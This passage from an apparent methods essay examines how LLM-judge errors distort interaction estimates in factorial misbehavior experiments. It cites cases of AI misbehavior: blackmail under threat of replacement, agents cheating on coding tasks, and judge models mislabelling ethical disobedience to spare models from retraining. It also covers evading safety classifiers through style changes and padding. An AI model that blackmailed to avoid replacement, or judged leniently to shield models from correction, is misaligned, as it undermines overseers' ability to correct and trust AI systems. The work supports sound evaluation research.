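A false-positive rate half the control rate is enough to create a noticeable interaction. Confirming such a rate would also take many human labels. Even if humans check 300 clean transcripts and the judge flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Even with perfect specificity, imperfect sensitivity can distort odds ratios. The odds compare flagged transcripts with unflagged ones, and the unflagged group includes the misbehavior that the judge missed. The observed odds are *sp*/(1 − *sp*), and the sensitivity in the denominator doesn't cancel when one divides one set of odds by another. For the model that often misbehaves, a judge with 90% sensitivity and no false positives gives an interaction odds ratio of 0.60 instead of 1, slightly worse than the 0.64 from the example judge. For the model that rarely misbehaves, it gives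 0.95, because odds and rates are similar when an outcome is uncommon.

Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With no false positives, lowering sensitivity to 80% reduced the estimated log odds ratio by less than 1% when 1.95% of people had cancer and by 3% when 7.5% did. They therefore advise researchers studying rare cancers to concentrate on eliminating false positives, provided that the error is constant. That advice suits experiments in which misbehavior is rare in every condition, but not those in which a factor raises the rate to 90%, because missed misbehavior then causes most of the distortion.

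### Logistic regression with misclassified labels

Constant judge error can create an interaction on the odds scale. Researchers often measure interactions on this scale because they use logistic regression, which models the log odds of an outcome as a sum of effects. To test for an interaction, they add a product term, which equals 1 only when both factors are present. Its coefficient is the logarithm of the interaction odds ratio. *A Tutorial on Interaction* calls this the most common approach in practice and attributes its popularity largely to convenience, since standard software reports the coefficient automatically. It cites a review of 75 epidemiological studies, in which 61% assessed an interaction or a related measure but only one reported a measure on the additive scale.

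The main early treatment is Neuhaus's *Bias and efficiency loss due to misclassified responses in binary regression* (1999). *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) credits Neuhaus with general expressions for the bias, which also cover error rates that depend on a predictor. With constant error, the observed labels follow a model given in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses* (Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya, 2016). The model has the same form as *q* = *f* + *Jp*, with a logistic curve in place of *p*. The resulting curve for *q* runs from *f* to *s* instead of from 0 to 1, so an ordinary logistic regression has the wrong shape.

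Ignoring the judge's error moves the estimated coefficient of the product term away from zero in both models. In the model that rarely misbehaves, the true coefficient is zero and the regression estimates 0.59 on average. In the model that often misbehaves, it estimates −0.45. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that ignoring the error may severely bias the coefficients toward zero, which fairly describes a single factor's effect but not the product term.

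The regression's fit can't reveal this distortion, because a model with a product term has four coefficients for four conditions and fits the observed rates exactly, whatever errors the judge makes. The error rates can't be calculated from the observed rates either, since four numbers can't determine four true rates plus *s* and *f*. They can be estimated from larger datasets with many predictor values. Hochstedler Webb and Wells do this without any trusted labels, using continuous predictors and assuming that *J* is positive. But Chatterjee and colleagues cite a warning that such estimates are unreliable when few of the true rates are below 10% or above 90%. The logistic curve is nearly straight between those values, so a strong effect recorded by a poor judge looks much like a weak effect recorded by a good one.

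The efficiency loss in Neuhaus's title is the loss of information due to judge errors, which remains even if the analyst knows the error rates and models them correctly. A judge label contains a fraction of the information about the log odds that an error-free label does. That fraction is *J* times the local shrinkage factor. For the example judge, it is 72% at a true rate of 50%, 28% at 95% and 13% at 1%. A researcher studying behavior that occurs in 1% of transcripts would therefore need nearly eight times as many judge labels as error-free ones to estimate its log odds equally well.

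An analyst who knows *s* and *f* can remove the bias by using a regression with a modified curve. R Documentation's *mis* describes a function for this in the statistical language R and cites Neuhaus. But Luan, Pan and colleagues (2005) show in *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome* that removing the bias increases the variance, so in a small study the adjusted estimate can have a larger average squared error than the unadjusted one.

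### The choice between percentage points and odds

An advantage of measuring interactions in percentage points is that constant judge error only shrinks them, by the factor *J*. In the two models with no odds-ratio interaction, the true interactions in percentage points are +22.5 and −20.1. With the example judge, the measured interactions are +19.2 and −17.1, so both have the right sign and roughly the right size.

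Percentage points also suit practical decisions. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives the example of a hypothetical drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4 to 9% in people with another. The risk ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second. The same calculation applies when a developer is deciding where to remove a trigger for misbehavior.

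The case for odds is strongest when rates are near 0 or 100%, where the limits of the percentage scale restrict how far a rate can fall or rise. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was 86% under threat alone, so adding the goal conflict could raise it by at most 14 points. If the goal conflict on its own raises the rate by more than that, the interaction in percentage points has to be negative. Odds have no such ceiling, so they are better suited to testing whether one factor changes a model's susceptibility to another. Logistic models also never predict rates below 0 or above 100%, which makes them easier to fit when a study includes many other variables. The tutorial mentions evidence from meta-analyses that ratios vary less between studies than differences do, but adds that this may only reflect differences in statistical power.

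These are good reasons to care about the true odds, but they don't apply to the observed odds. The judge's false positives set a floor on the observed rate, and its false negatives set a ceiling. The odds scale is most sensitive near rates of 0 and 1, where the judge is least informative.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* recommends reporting both scales in almost every case, but for a judged experiment this is sensible only if the odds results include an allowance for judge error. Take the observed rates of 6.7, 14.3, 14.3 and 41.0%, and suppose the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is anywhere from 0 to 5%. The true interaction is then between 21.3 and 22.5 percentage points, while the true interaction odds ratio is between 1, which means no interaction, and 1.89. A researcher with these results can report the percentage-point interaction with some confidence, but needs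 a better estimate of the false-positive rate to say whether there is an interaction in the odds.

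## Judge error that differs between conditions

Measuring interactions in percentage points protects against judge error only if the judge's error rates are the same in all four conditions. If its sensitivity or false-positive rate differs in even one condition, its errors can create a false interaction, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

### Separate error rates for each condition

Let $s_{ij}$ and $f_{ij}$ be the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate in the condition with true rate $p_{ij}$. The observed rate there is

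$$q_{ij} = f_{ij} + (s_{ij} - f_{ij})\,p_{ij}$$

Take the condition with neither factor as the baseline, with error rates *s* and *f*, and write the error rates in any other condition as *s* + Δ*s* and *f* + Δ*f*. The observed rate in that condition then equals the rate that constant error would produce, plus a shift:

$$q = f + Jp + \underbrace{\Delta f\,(1-p) + \Delta s\,p}_{\text{shift } d}$$

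A higher false-positive rate adds flags only among clean transcripts, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. A change in sensitivity affects only the misbehaving transcripts, which make up *p*. The observed interaction is therefore

$$q_{11} - q_{10} - q_{01} + q_{00} = J(p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}) + d_{11} - d_{10} - d_{01}$$

The first term is the same shrunken interaction that appears when judge error is constant across conditions. The three shifts can raise or lower the measured interaction, whether or not the factors interact.

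The effect of a change in judge error on the observed misbehavior rate depends on the true rate. If 5% of transcripts in a condition show misbehavior, a 10-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 9.5 points to the observed rate, while a 10-point rise in sensitivity adds only half a point. At a true rate of 95%, the same rise in the false-positive rate adds half a point, and the rise in sensitivity adds 9.5 points.

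For studies that compare two prompts, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* defines a condition's signed error as the observed rate minus the true rate. It shows that the measured difference between two prompts is wrong by the difference between their signed errors. With four conditions, the measured interaction is wrong by the four signed errors, added and subtracted in the same way as the rates. This also covers a judge whose error rates are the same in every condition, because equal error rates produce different signed errors when the true rates differ.

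### False, hidden and reversed interactions

The table below shows what happens when one of the example judge's error rates changes in some conditions. All the rates are invented and are listed in this order: neither factor, first factor only, second factor only, both factors.

| True rates | Change in the judge's error | Observed rates | True interaction | Observed interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
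| 10, 20, 20, 30% | *f* is 15% with both factors | 13.5, 22, 22, 37.5% | 0 points | +7 points |
| 10, 20, 20, 50% | *s* is 60% with both factors | 13.5, 22, 22, 32.5% | +20 points | +2 points |
| 10, 20, 20, 50% | *s* is 50% with both factors | 13.5, 22, 22, 27.5% | +20 points | −3 points |
| 10, 20, 40, 50% | *f* is 15% whenever the first factor is present | 13.5, 30, 39, 52.5% | 0 points | −3 points |

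If the true misbehavior rates are 10% with neither factor, 20% with either factor alone and 30% with both, a judge with constant error rates would produce no measured interaction on average. If its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 15% only when both factors are present, it flags an extra 10% of the clean transcripts in that condition. Clean transcripts make up 70% of the condition, so the observed rate rises by 7 percentage points, all of which appear as an interaction. The usual test would find this false interaction significant in about 13% of experiments with 100 transcripts per condition and about 76% with 1,000, instead of the intended 5%.

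A loss of sensitivity can hide a large interaction. With true rates of 10, 20, 20 and 50%, the true interaction is 20 points, and constant error would reduce the measured interaction to 17. If sensitivity falls to 60% where both factors are present, the judge misses another 30% of the misbehavior in that condition. Half the transcripts there show misbehavior, so the observed rate drops by 15 points and the measured interaction falls to 2 points. It disappears at a sensitivity of 56%. At 50%, it becomes −3 points, so factors that reinforce each other appear to substitute slightly for each other.

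The observed rates alone can't show whether the judge's error differs between conditions. Rates of 13.5, 22, 22 and 37.5% could contain a false interaction of 7 points. But a judge with constant error would produce the same four rates if the true joint rate were 38.2%, which would mean a real interaction of 8.2 points. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, makes the related point that in studies comparing cultures, context can change how a measurement responds to the thing it measures. Bulbulia treats this as a causal problem, which the statistical invariance tests common in that field can't resolve.

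Pooled accuracy figures can't reveal this problem either. Suppose one judge has 90% sensitivity in three conditions and 60% in the fourth, as in the hidden interaction above, and another has 75% sensitivity everywhere. Both have a 5% false-positive rate. Across 100 transcripts per condition, each judge on average catches 75 of the 100 misbehaving transcripts and wrongly flags 15 of the 300 clean ones. They have the same pooled sensitivity, the same 90% agreement with the correct labels, and the same F1 score (a common summary that combines missed cases with false alarms). But the measured interaction is 14 points with the judge whose error is constant and 2 points with the other. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* therefore argues that researchers should validate the specific comparison they plan to publish. Even a separate F1 score for each condition wouldn't be enough, because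 F1 ignores the clean transcripts that the judge labels correctly.

### Error that depends on only one factor

The last row of the table shows a false interaction even though the judge's false-positive rate depends only on the first factor. The rate is 5% without that factor and 15% with it. This error distorts the first factor's effect, and some of it also remains in the interaction instead of canceling out.

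The second factor raises the true rate by 30 points in both cases, from 10 to 40% and from 20 to 50%. Without the first factor, *J* is 0.85 and the judge reports an increase of 25.5 points. With the first factor, *J* is only 0.75, because false positives have brought *f* closer to *s*, and the judge reports 22.5. The difference is −3 points. In general, if the judge's error depends on the first factor alone,

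$$\text{observed interaction} = J \times \text{true interaction} + (\Delta s - \Delta f)(p_{11} - p_{10})$$

Here Δ*s* is zero, so the distortion is −Δ*f* times the second factor's effect when the first is present, or −0.10 × 30 points.

The first factor's own effect is distorted more than the interaction. Its true value is 10 points with or without the second factor, but the judge's labels give 13.5 points with it and 16.5 without it. The extra false positives raise the observed rate both with and without the second factor, so they mostly cancel in the interaction. They don't cancel exactly because the second factor raises the rate of misbehavior, which leaves fewer clean transcripts to flag wrongly. This distortion of the interaction disappears if the second factor has no effect when the first is present. It also disappears if sensitivity and the false-positive rate rise by the same number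 of points, since *J* then stays the same.

The same extra error therefore distorts the interaction most when it occurs in only one condition. For the true rates of 10, 20, 20 and 30%, a 10-point rise in the false positive rate adds 7 points to the interaction if it occurs only when both factors are present, but subtracts 1 point if it occurs whenever the first factor is present.

Risk ratios can be more robust here, provided that the judge never flags a clean transcript. With *f* = 0 everywhere, the observed ratio of risk ratios is

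$$\frac{q_{11}\,q_{00}}{q_{10}\,q_{01}} = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}} \times \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}$$

If sensitivity depends on only one factor, the last fraction is 1 and the interaction in risk ratios is unchanged, although the interaction in percentage points may change. If sensitivity is 60% where both factors are present and 90% in the other conditions, the last fraction is two-thirds, and a true ratio of 1.25 is measured as 0.83.

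The separate effects have no such protection. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated studies with perfect specificity in which the test detected 97.5% of infections in one group and 92.5% in the other. The median estimated odds ratio was 1.09 times the true one when detection was better among the vaccinated, and 0.96 times when it was better among the unvaccinated. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which group has the more sensitive test.

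### Small effects and small differences in accuracy

The changes in the examples above are large, but a difference of a few points can reverse a small effect. In Schultzberg's example, the two conditions are the old and new versions of a product built on a language model. His judge looks for good outputs, so its sensitivity is the probability that it passes an output that deserves to pass. The judge has the example judge's error rates on the old version, but its sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new one.

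The new version raises the true pass rate by 2.0 points, to 65%. Constant error would shrink that gain to 1.7 points. The lost sensitivity removes 3% of the 65% of outputs that deserve to pass, or 1.95 points, so the observed pass rate falls by 0.25 points even though quality improved. An effect changes sign whenever the shift caused by the change in judge error is larger than *J* times the true effect and points the other way. With these numbers, a loss of just over 2.6 points of sensitivity is enough.

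Schultzberg also considers a true gain of 1.6 points from a pass rate of 60%, with 1,000 tasks per version. The same 3-point loss of sensitivity gives the observed effect the wrong sign 58% of the time. If the judge's error were constant, chance alone would produce the wrong sign in about 27% of such comparisons. With more data, wrong signs would become rarer under constant error but more common under the loss of sensitivity, reaching about 76% with 10,000 tasks per version.

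In a comparison of two conditions, the shift can't exceed the larger of the changes in sensitivity and false-positive rate. An interaction can contain three such shifts, all in the same direction. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate can each differ from the baseline by up to 3 points, the interaction can be distorted by up to 9 points. For the example judge, that could reverse the sign of any true interaction smaller than about 10.6 points. This worst case is improbable, but an accuracy difference that seems acceptable for two conditions may be too large for four.

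### Judges that treat identical behavior differently

Randomly assigning runs to conditions doesn't remove these errors, since they arise after the model has acted. *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification* (Heng and Shaw, 2022) describes two ways they enter randomized medical trials. Patients or assessors who know who received the treatment may report its results more favorably. A treatment can also make the disease easier or harder to detect, which biases the results even with perfect blinding. Similarly, in judged experiments, a judge may classify identical behavior differently depending on the condition, or a factor may change the behavior so that a perfectly consistent judge misses more of it.

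A judge can usually infer the condition from the transcript. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the emails announced the replacement. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information affects verdicts. They gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses several times, changing only a sentence in the judge's instructions that said what its scores would mean for the evaluated model. In most comparisons, warning the judges that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown made them less likely to call a response unsafe.

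If judges were similarly lenient toward models threatened with replacement, their sensitivity would be lower only in the conditions that include the threat. But the experiment doesn't establish that this happens. Its judges were told that their scores would decide what happened to the model, whereas the threat in Anthropic's emails doesn't depend on any judge. The three judges are also older models.

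The grading procedure can also make judge error differ between conditions. *Judged in Company* (2026) shows that when a language model grades several items in one prompt, its verdict on each item depends on the others in the batch. If each batch contains transcripts from only one condition, the surrounding items differ systematically between conditions, and the judge's errors may too. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) finds that judges tend to apply a rule more leniently when it appears in a full set of rules than when it appears alone. Giving the judge a longer list of rules in some conditions could therefore reduce its sensitivity in those conditions, even if the definition of misbehavior stays the same.

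Researchers can avoid both problems by using the same instructions throughout and judging each transcript separately. Hiding the condition is harder, because the judge may need the context. When Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle about personal considerations, its message was threatening only to a reader who knew about the affair. A more practical check is to edit the sentences that reveal the condition, leave the model's actions unchanged, and have the judge score both versions. If the edit doesn't change whether the actions count as misbehavior, but the verdicts differ systematically, the judge is inconsistent.

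### Factors that change how blatant the behavior is

A judge could pass that check and still have different error rates in each condition if the mix of misbehavior differs. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant misbehavior and 45% of veiled misbehavior in every condition (these numbers are invented). If 90% of the misbehavior in a condition is blatant, the judge's sensitivity there is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If only 30% is blatant, its sensitivity is 60%. This is the same drop from 90% to 60% that hid most of the 20-point interaction.

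The same can happen with false positives. Suppose the judge flags 2% of ordinary clean transcripts and 22% of clean transcripts in which the model considers misbehaving but decides against it. If the model considers misbehaving in 15% of clean transcripts, the judge's overall false-positive rate is 5%. If the model does so in 65% of them, the rate is 15%. Two factors could therefore produce the false interaction of 7 points if together they make the model deliberate more but don't make it misbehave more than their separate effects would predict.

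Medical researchers call this variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define it as variation in a test's performance among subgroups of a population. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons for it: most tests impose a cutoff on a continuous trait, and populations differ in how severe their cases are. Both reasons apply to misbehavior, which ranges from a vague hint to an explicit threat.

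Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rarer. If judges follow this pattern, their sensitivity and false positive rate both rise with the rate of misbehavior, which exaggerates a factor's effect. A factor that leads models to hide their misbehavior would instead reduce sensitivity, so researchers can't assume a direction for the bias.

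The hidden interaction looks different when the transcripts are divided by type, as in the table below. Blatant cases make up 90% of the misbehavior in the first three conditions and 30% in the fourth. The last column shows each type's interaction multiplied by the judge's chance of flagging misbehavior of that type.

| Type of transcript | Neither factor | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction (points) | Chance of a flag | Contribution (points) |
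|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant misbehavior | 9% | 18% | 18% | 15% | −12 | 95% | −11.4 |
| Veiled misbehavior | 1% | 2% | 2% | 35% | +32 | 45% | +14.4 |
| Clean | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% | −20 | 5% | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to the observed 2 points. The true interaction is −12 + 32 = 20 points, because it counts both kinds of misbehavior equally. A consistent judge gives veiled misbehavior less than half the weight of blatant misbehavior, so its total is small despite a large change in behavior. With both factors present, blatant misbehavior is slightly rarer than with either alone, while veiled misbehavior is far more common. A single corrected rate wouldn't show this difference, which would matter to someone studying what makes models dangerous.

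Training can also change how easy misbehavior is to detect. Khursheed and colleagues found that when models trained to follow a written set of rules cheated on coding tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating than they did with the original model.

Heng and Shaw describe a medical puzzle that may have a similar explanation. In a trial of the drug finasteride, 18.4% of the men who took it were diagnosed with prostate cancer, compared with 24.4% of those on a placebo. But high-grade cancer was more common with the drug (6.4% against 5.1%). Follow-up studies suggested that errors in detecting or grading the tumors might explain the difference in high-grade cancer. Heng and Shaw note that in some trials the treatment changed the organ's size or the tumor's pattern, which can make a disease easier or harder to find.

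A changed mix can even reverse a comparison if scenarios differ in how hard they are to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows this for judges that compare two versions of a coding agent on the same tasks. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 tasks, the new version solves 30 that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved, a true gain of 10 points. If *J* is 0.4 on the tasks gained and 0.9 on those lost, the measured change is 12 − 18 = −6 points. The judge applies the same standard to both versions, but it detects losses more reliably than gains. A factor that increased blackmail in a scenario where it is hard to spot and reduced it in one where it is obvious would have the same effect.

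Li separates the two sources by comparing the judge's verdicts on different agents that attempted the same task with the same true outcome. He attributes errors that depend only on the task and outcome to the mix of tasks, and treats the remainder as specific to the agent. The remainder doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent, because two failed solutions to the same task can differ in how close to correct they look. Li also cautions that the split is a prediction and doesn't identify causes.

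Another way to look for a changed mix is to record how clear each case is. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which studies agents that exceed their instructions, the judge marks a flagged transcript as a "tough call" if the action was close to the limit of what the user had allowed. A larger share of tough calls in one condition would suggest behavior there is harder to classify. However, the judge marks only transcripts it flags, so the marks give no direct information about the veiled misbehavior it misses.

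When a scoring pipeline has several stages, its overall error rate can differ between conditions even if each stage's error rate is constant, because the share of transcripts each stage handles can change. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* studies a scorer that labels some responses by fixed rules and sends ambiguous ones to a language model. Suppose the rules wrongly flag 2% of the clean transcripts they handle, and the language model wrongly flags 20% of those it handles. If a factor raises the share of clean transcripts that go to the language model from 10% to 50%, the overall false-positive rate rises from 3.8% to 11%.

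Better labels can't help if a factor changes what counts as misbehavior. The same paper measures how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. One of its prompts allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so a detailed answer about a nonexistent film complied with the instruction. A prompt that appealed to authority raised the rate of such claims by 15 points relative to the hypothetical prompt, according to the paper's reference labels, and the interval excluded zero. The paper doesn't interpret this difference as an effect of pressure, because the two prompts don't share a definition of a wrong answer. A two-by-two experiment would have the same problem if one factor's wording permitted the agent to share documents it had to keep confidential in the other conditions.

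## Evidence on how judge error varies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a judge's error rates often change with who produced a text, how it is written and what the judge is told about the label's purpose. These studies cover coding agents, harmful answers, refusals and disobedience. None of them measured sensitivity and false-positive rates in every condition of a factorial misbehavior experiment. Their results make it likely that error rates differ between conditions in such experiments, but don't show by how much.

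### Three judges and 35 coding agents

Li ran the most detailed test, which asked whether three judges make the same mistakes on the work of 35 coding agents. All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model run commands, and differed mainly in which model they used. Each agent tried to fix the same 250 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses a project's own tests to decide whether a fix works. The judges received the bug report and the proposed fix, but not the test results. A false positive here is a failed fix that the judge accepts.

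If the judges' errors depended only on the bug and the test result, it wouldn't matter which agent wrote a failed fix. Li shuffled the agents' names among fixes for the same bug with the same test result, then recalculated how much acceptance rates varied between agents. For each of the three judges, none of the 9,999 shuffles produced as much variation as the real data.

| Judge | Median false-positive rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median share of working fixes rejected |
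|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Some of this range reflects which bugs each agent failed to fix, and the rates are noisy for agents with few failures. But judges also accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. Among failures on the same bug, the false-positive rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' working fixes, but that increase was smaller, so *J* was lower for stronger agents. Li later found the same pattern in eight agents built on OpenHands, a different framework, although these agents worked on the same 250 bugs.

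Li had also chosen 20 pairs of successive agent versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across three judges. For each comparison, he calculated the difference that constant error would produce and subtracted it from the difference the judge reported. The remainder was detectably different from zero in 32 of the 60 comparisons, versus about 1% for a simulated judge whose errors depended only on the bug and the test result.

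On average, the remainder favored the newer version by 6.8 points. In a two-by-two experiment, a shift of that size in one condition would create a false interaction about as large as the 7-point one in the invented example above. In one comparison, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its high-effort successor, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6. The intervals for both gains excluded zero. The judges still ranked the 35 agents roughly correctly and never turned a significant improvement into a significant decline.

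The findings warrant caution, partly because this is a preprint with a single author. Li finalized the analysis plan before collecting the main verdicts but kept it in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the order. The tests also give wrong results for some fixes. A GPT-5.5 reviewer that could see the official solution disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of fixes that most judges had accepted even though they failed the tests. These disputes were no more common for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern, but no human has checked the fixes.

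The outcome is also task success rather than misbehavior. A strong agent's failed fix may be hard to tell from a working one, but that doesn't imply that a strong model's blackmail is hard to tell from an innocent email. Results vary even among measures of task success. On 1,106 web-agent runs labeled by experts, Li detected errors that depended on the agent in only 5 of 14 language-model judges. Those judges accepted a failure more often if other agents had solved the same task, whereas the coding judges accepted a failure less often in that case. The direction of a judge's bias may therefore depend on the kind of task.

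### Safety judges under changes of style, length and attack

Safety judges, which decide whether a model's answer is harmful, are closer to the judges in misbehavior experiments. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote every answer as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels in 99 to 100% of cases. The table gives the share of harmful answers each judge missed, followed by its false-positive rate.

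| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

Each percentage rests on 50 answers, so chance could explain differences of a few points. But the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers when they were stories and 6 in their original form. The story style lowered both sensitivity and the false-positive rate for three of the judges, but LLaMA Guard's false positives rose from 6 to 9.

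In an invented example, a model writes in a narrative style only when both factors are present, and its true misbehavior rates are 10, 20, 20 and 30%, which have no interaction in percentage points. If the HarmBench classifier had its original error rates in the first three conditions and its story error rates in the fourth, the measured rates would be 28.6, 35.2, 35.2 and 29.0%. The style change alone would create a false interaction of −12.8 points.

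Extra text can cause more errors. When Eiras and colleagues appended a long harmless answer to each response, WildGuard went from missing one of 50 harmful answers to missing all 50. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate doubled to 24%, and it reached 94% as the appended text grew longer. ShieldGemma improved, with its miss rate falling from 50% to 28%. Adding a plain request to label the answer safe raised no judge's miss rate by more than 2 percentage points. These were deliberate attacks, but harmful text can also be surrounded by harmless text without an attack, such as when an agent sends one threatening email during a day of ordinary office work.

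Longer transcripts can also have a higher false-positive rate. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a judge reads each message separately and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and the researcher counts a transcript as misbehavior if any message is flagged. If the errors are independent, the false-positive rate is 4.9% for transcripts with 5 messages and 18.2% for those with 20. A factor that makes the model write more messages would then appear to make it misbehave more.

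*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect in attacks on language models. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. Each attempt is another chance for a false positive, and the paper finds that false positives contribute disproportionately to this attack's apparent success.

The same paper comes closest to a factorial study of judge error. It crosses five attack methods with four models and has at least 105 human-labeled answers for each combination. It reports that judge accuracy depends on the attack, the model and the kind of harm, and that four safety judges on average did only slightly better than a coin flip.

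That figure applies to unusually difficult cases, because people labeled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with that judge on 1,437 of 6,642. The sample leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge would label correctly and the harmful answers that that judge missed, so it can't provide a judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate for all the answers in a condition.

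### Differences between judges

Two judges can disagree even about refusals, which seem easy to recognize. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logged conversations with 15 chat models to study how users react to refusals. GPT-5.4 mini produced most of the main labels, and WildGuard labeled the responses separately. The two judges agreed on 89% of responses overall. But when GPT-4o-mini answered ordinary users, WildGuard disagreed with 82% of the main refusal labels, compared with 4 to 24% in the other 12 groups of conversations in the main analysis.

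Different refusal rates can't explain this gap. Under the main labels, about 13% of responses were refusals in both that group and a group of riskier conversations with GPT-4o, yet WildGuard disagreed with only 12.5% of the refusal labels in the riskier group. If both judges had constant error rates, two groups with the same observed refusal rate would have the same true rate, and so about the same disagreement. At least one judge's error rates must therefore have differed between the groups.

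Kireyev suggests that GPT-4o-mini often gives soft refusals, declining one thing while offering another. Among responses that both judges labeled, disagreement was highest for GPT-4.1-mini. WildGuard classified as refusals 38.5% of that model's responses marked compliant in the main labels, compared with under 8% for most groups. There are no human labels to show which judge was right.

A pipeline can also switch judges partway through, as happened with the main labels in that study. When OpenAI's content filter blocked a request to GPT-5.4 mini, the study used WildGuard's label instead. In a misbehavior experiment, a filter would probably block more transcripts in conditions that produce more harmful text, so the substitute judge would label a larger share of the transcripts in those conditions.

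Such a switch matters even if both judges are accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design labeled 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer provided. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the share of errors that were false positives fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

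At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the shorter prompt, about 17 of these would be false positives and 4 would be misses, compared with 11 false positives and 10 misses with the longer one. Changing the model also affected verdicts. On the 47 most disputed answers, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Reasoning effort made little difference. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because the designs' own majority verdict served as the correct label for 553 of the 600 answers.

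If the judge changes partway through an experiment, the new judge should therefore also label the transcripts that the old one scored.

### Judges that relabel behavior they approve of

In the summer 2026 follow-up to Anthropic's experiment, Lynch and colleagues held the transcripts fixed and varied how the judge's instructions described the label's use. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's order on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help maintain a surveillance system. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "noncompliant".

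One version of the instructions said that developers would use noncompliant transcripts as negative training examples, which would discourage such refusals in future models. With this version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 calls. It was wrong in 16.7% of calls when the instructions said the same about compliant transcripts, and in 27.8% when they mentioned no consequence. If disobedience were the misbehavior under study, changing one sentence in the instructions would have moved this judge's sensitivity from at most 14% to as much as 83%.

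Judges from other developers were much less affected. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave wrong labels in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls under the first version. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about topics that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the comparison doesn't show that the other judges are reliable in general.

Leaving the label's consequences out of the instructions doesn't remove every error of this kind. In the version without a consequence, the judges often reinterpreted an ethical refusal in their reasoning as obedience to some higher rule. In a misbehavior experiment, a conflict of goals could give the model a similar moral reason to disobey. A judge that excuses well-intentioned misbehavior would then have lower sensitivity in the conditions with the conflict.

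### Keeping the condition away from the judge

A factor can affect the judge most directly through the text that creates the condition, such as an email announcing the model's replacement. Researchers can hide this text from the judge by replacing the opening material with a summary that is identical in all four conditions. For Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the summary would mention Kyle's affair and Alex's access to email, because the judge needs both facts to recognize a threat.

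The model's own words may still reveal the condition. Researchers can test this by having another language model guess the condition from the edited transcript. With four equally common conditions, random guessing is right 25% of the time. The test should compare transcripts with the same human label, since otherwise the guesser could beat chance just because misbehavior is more common in some conditions.

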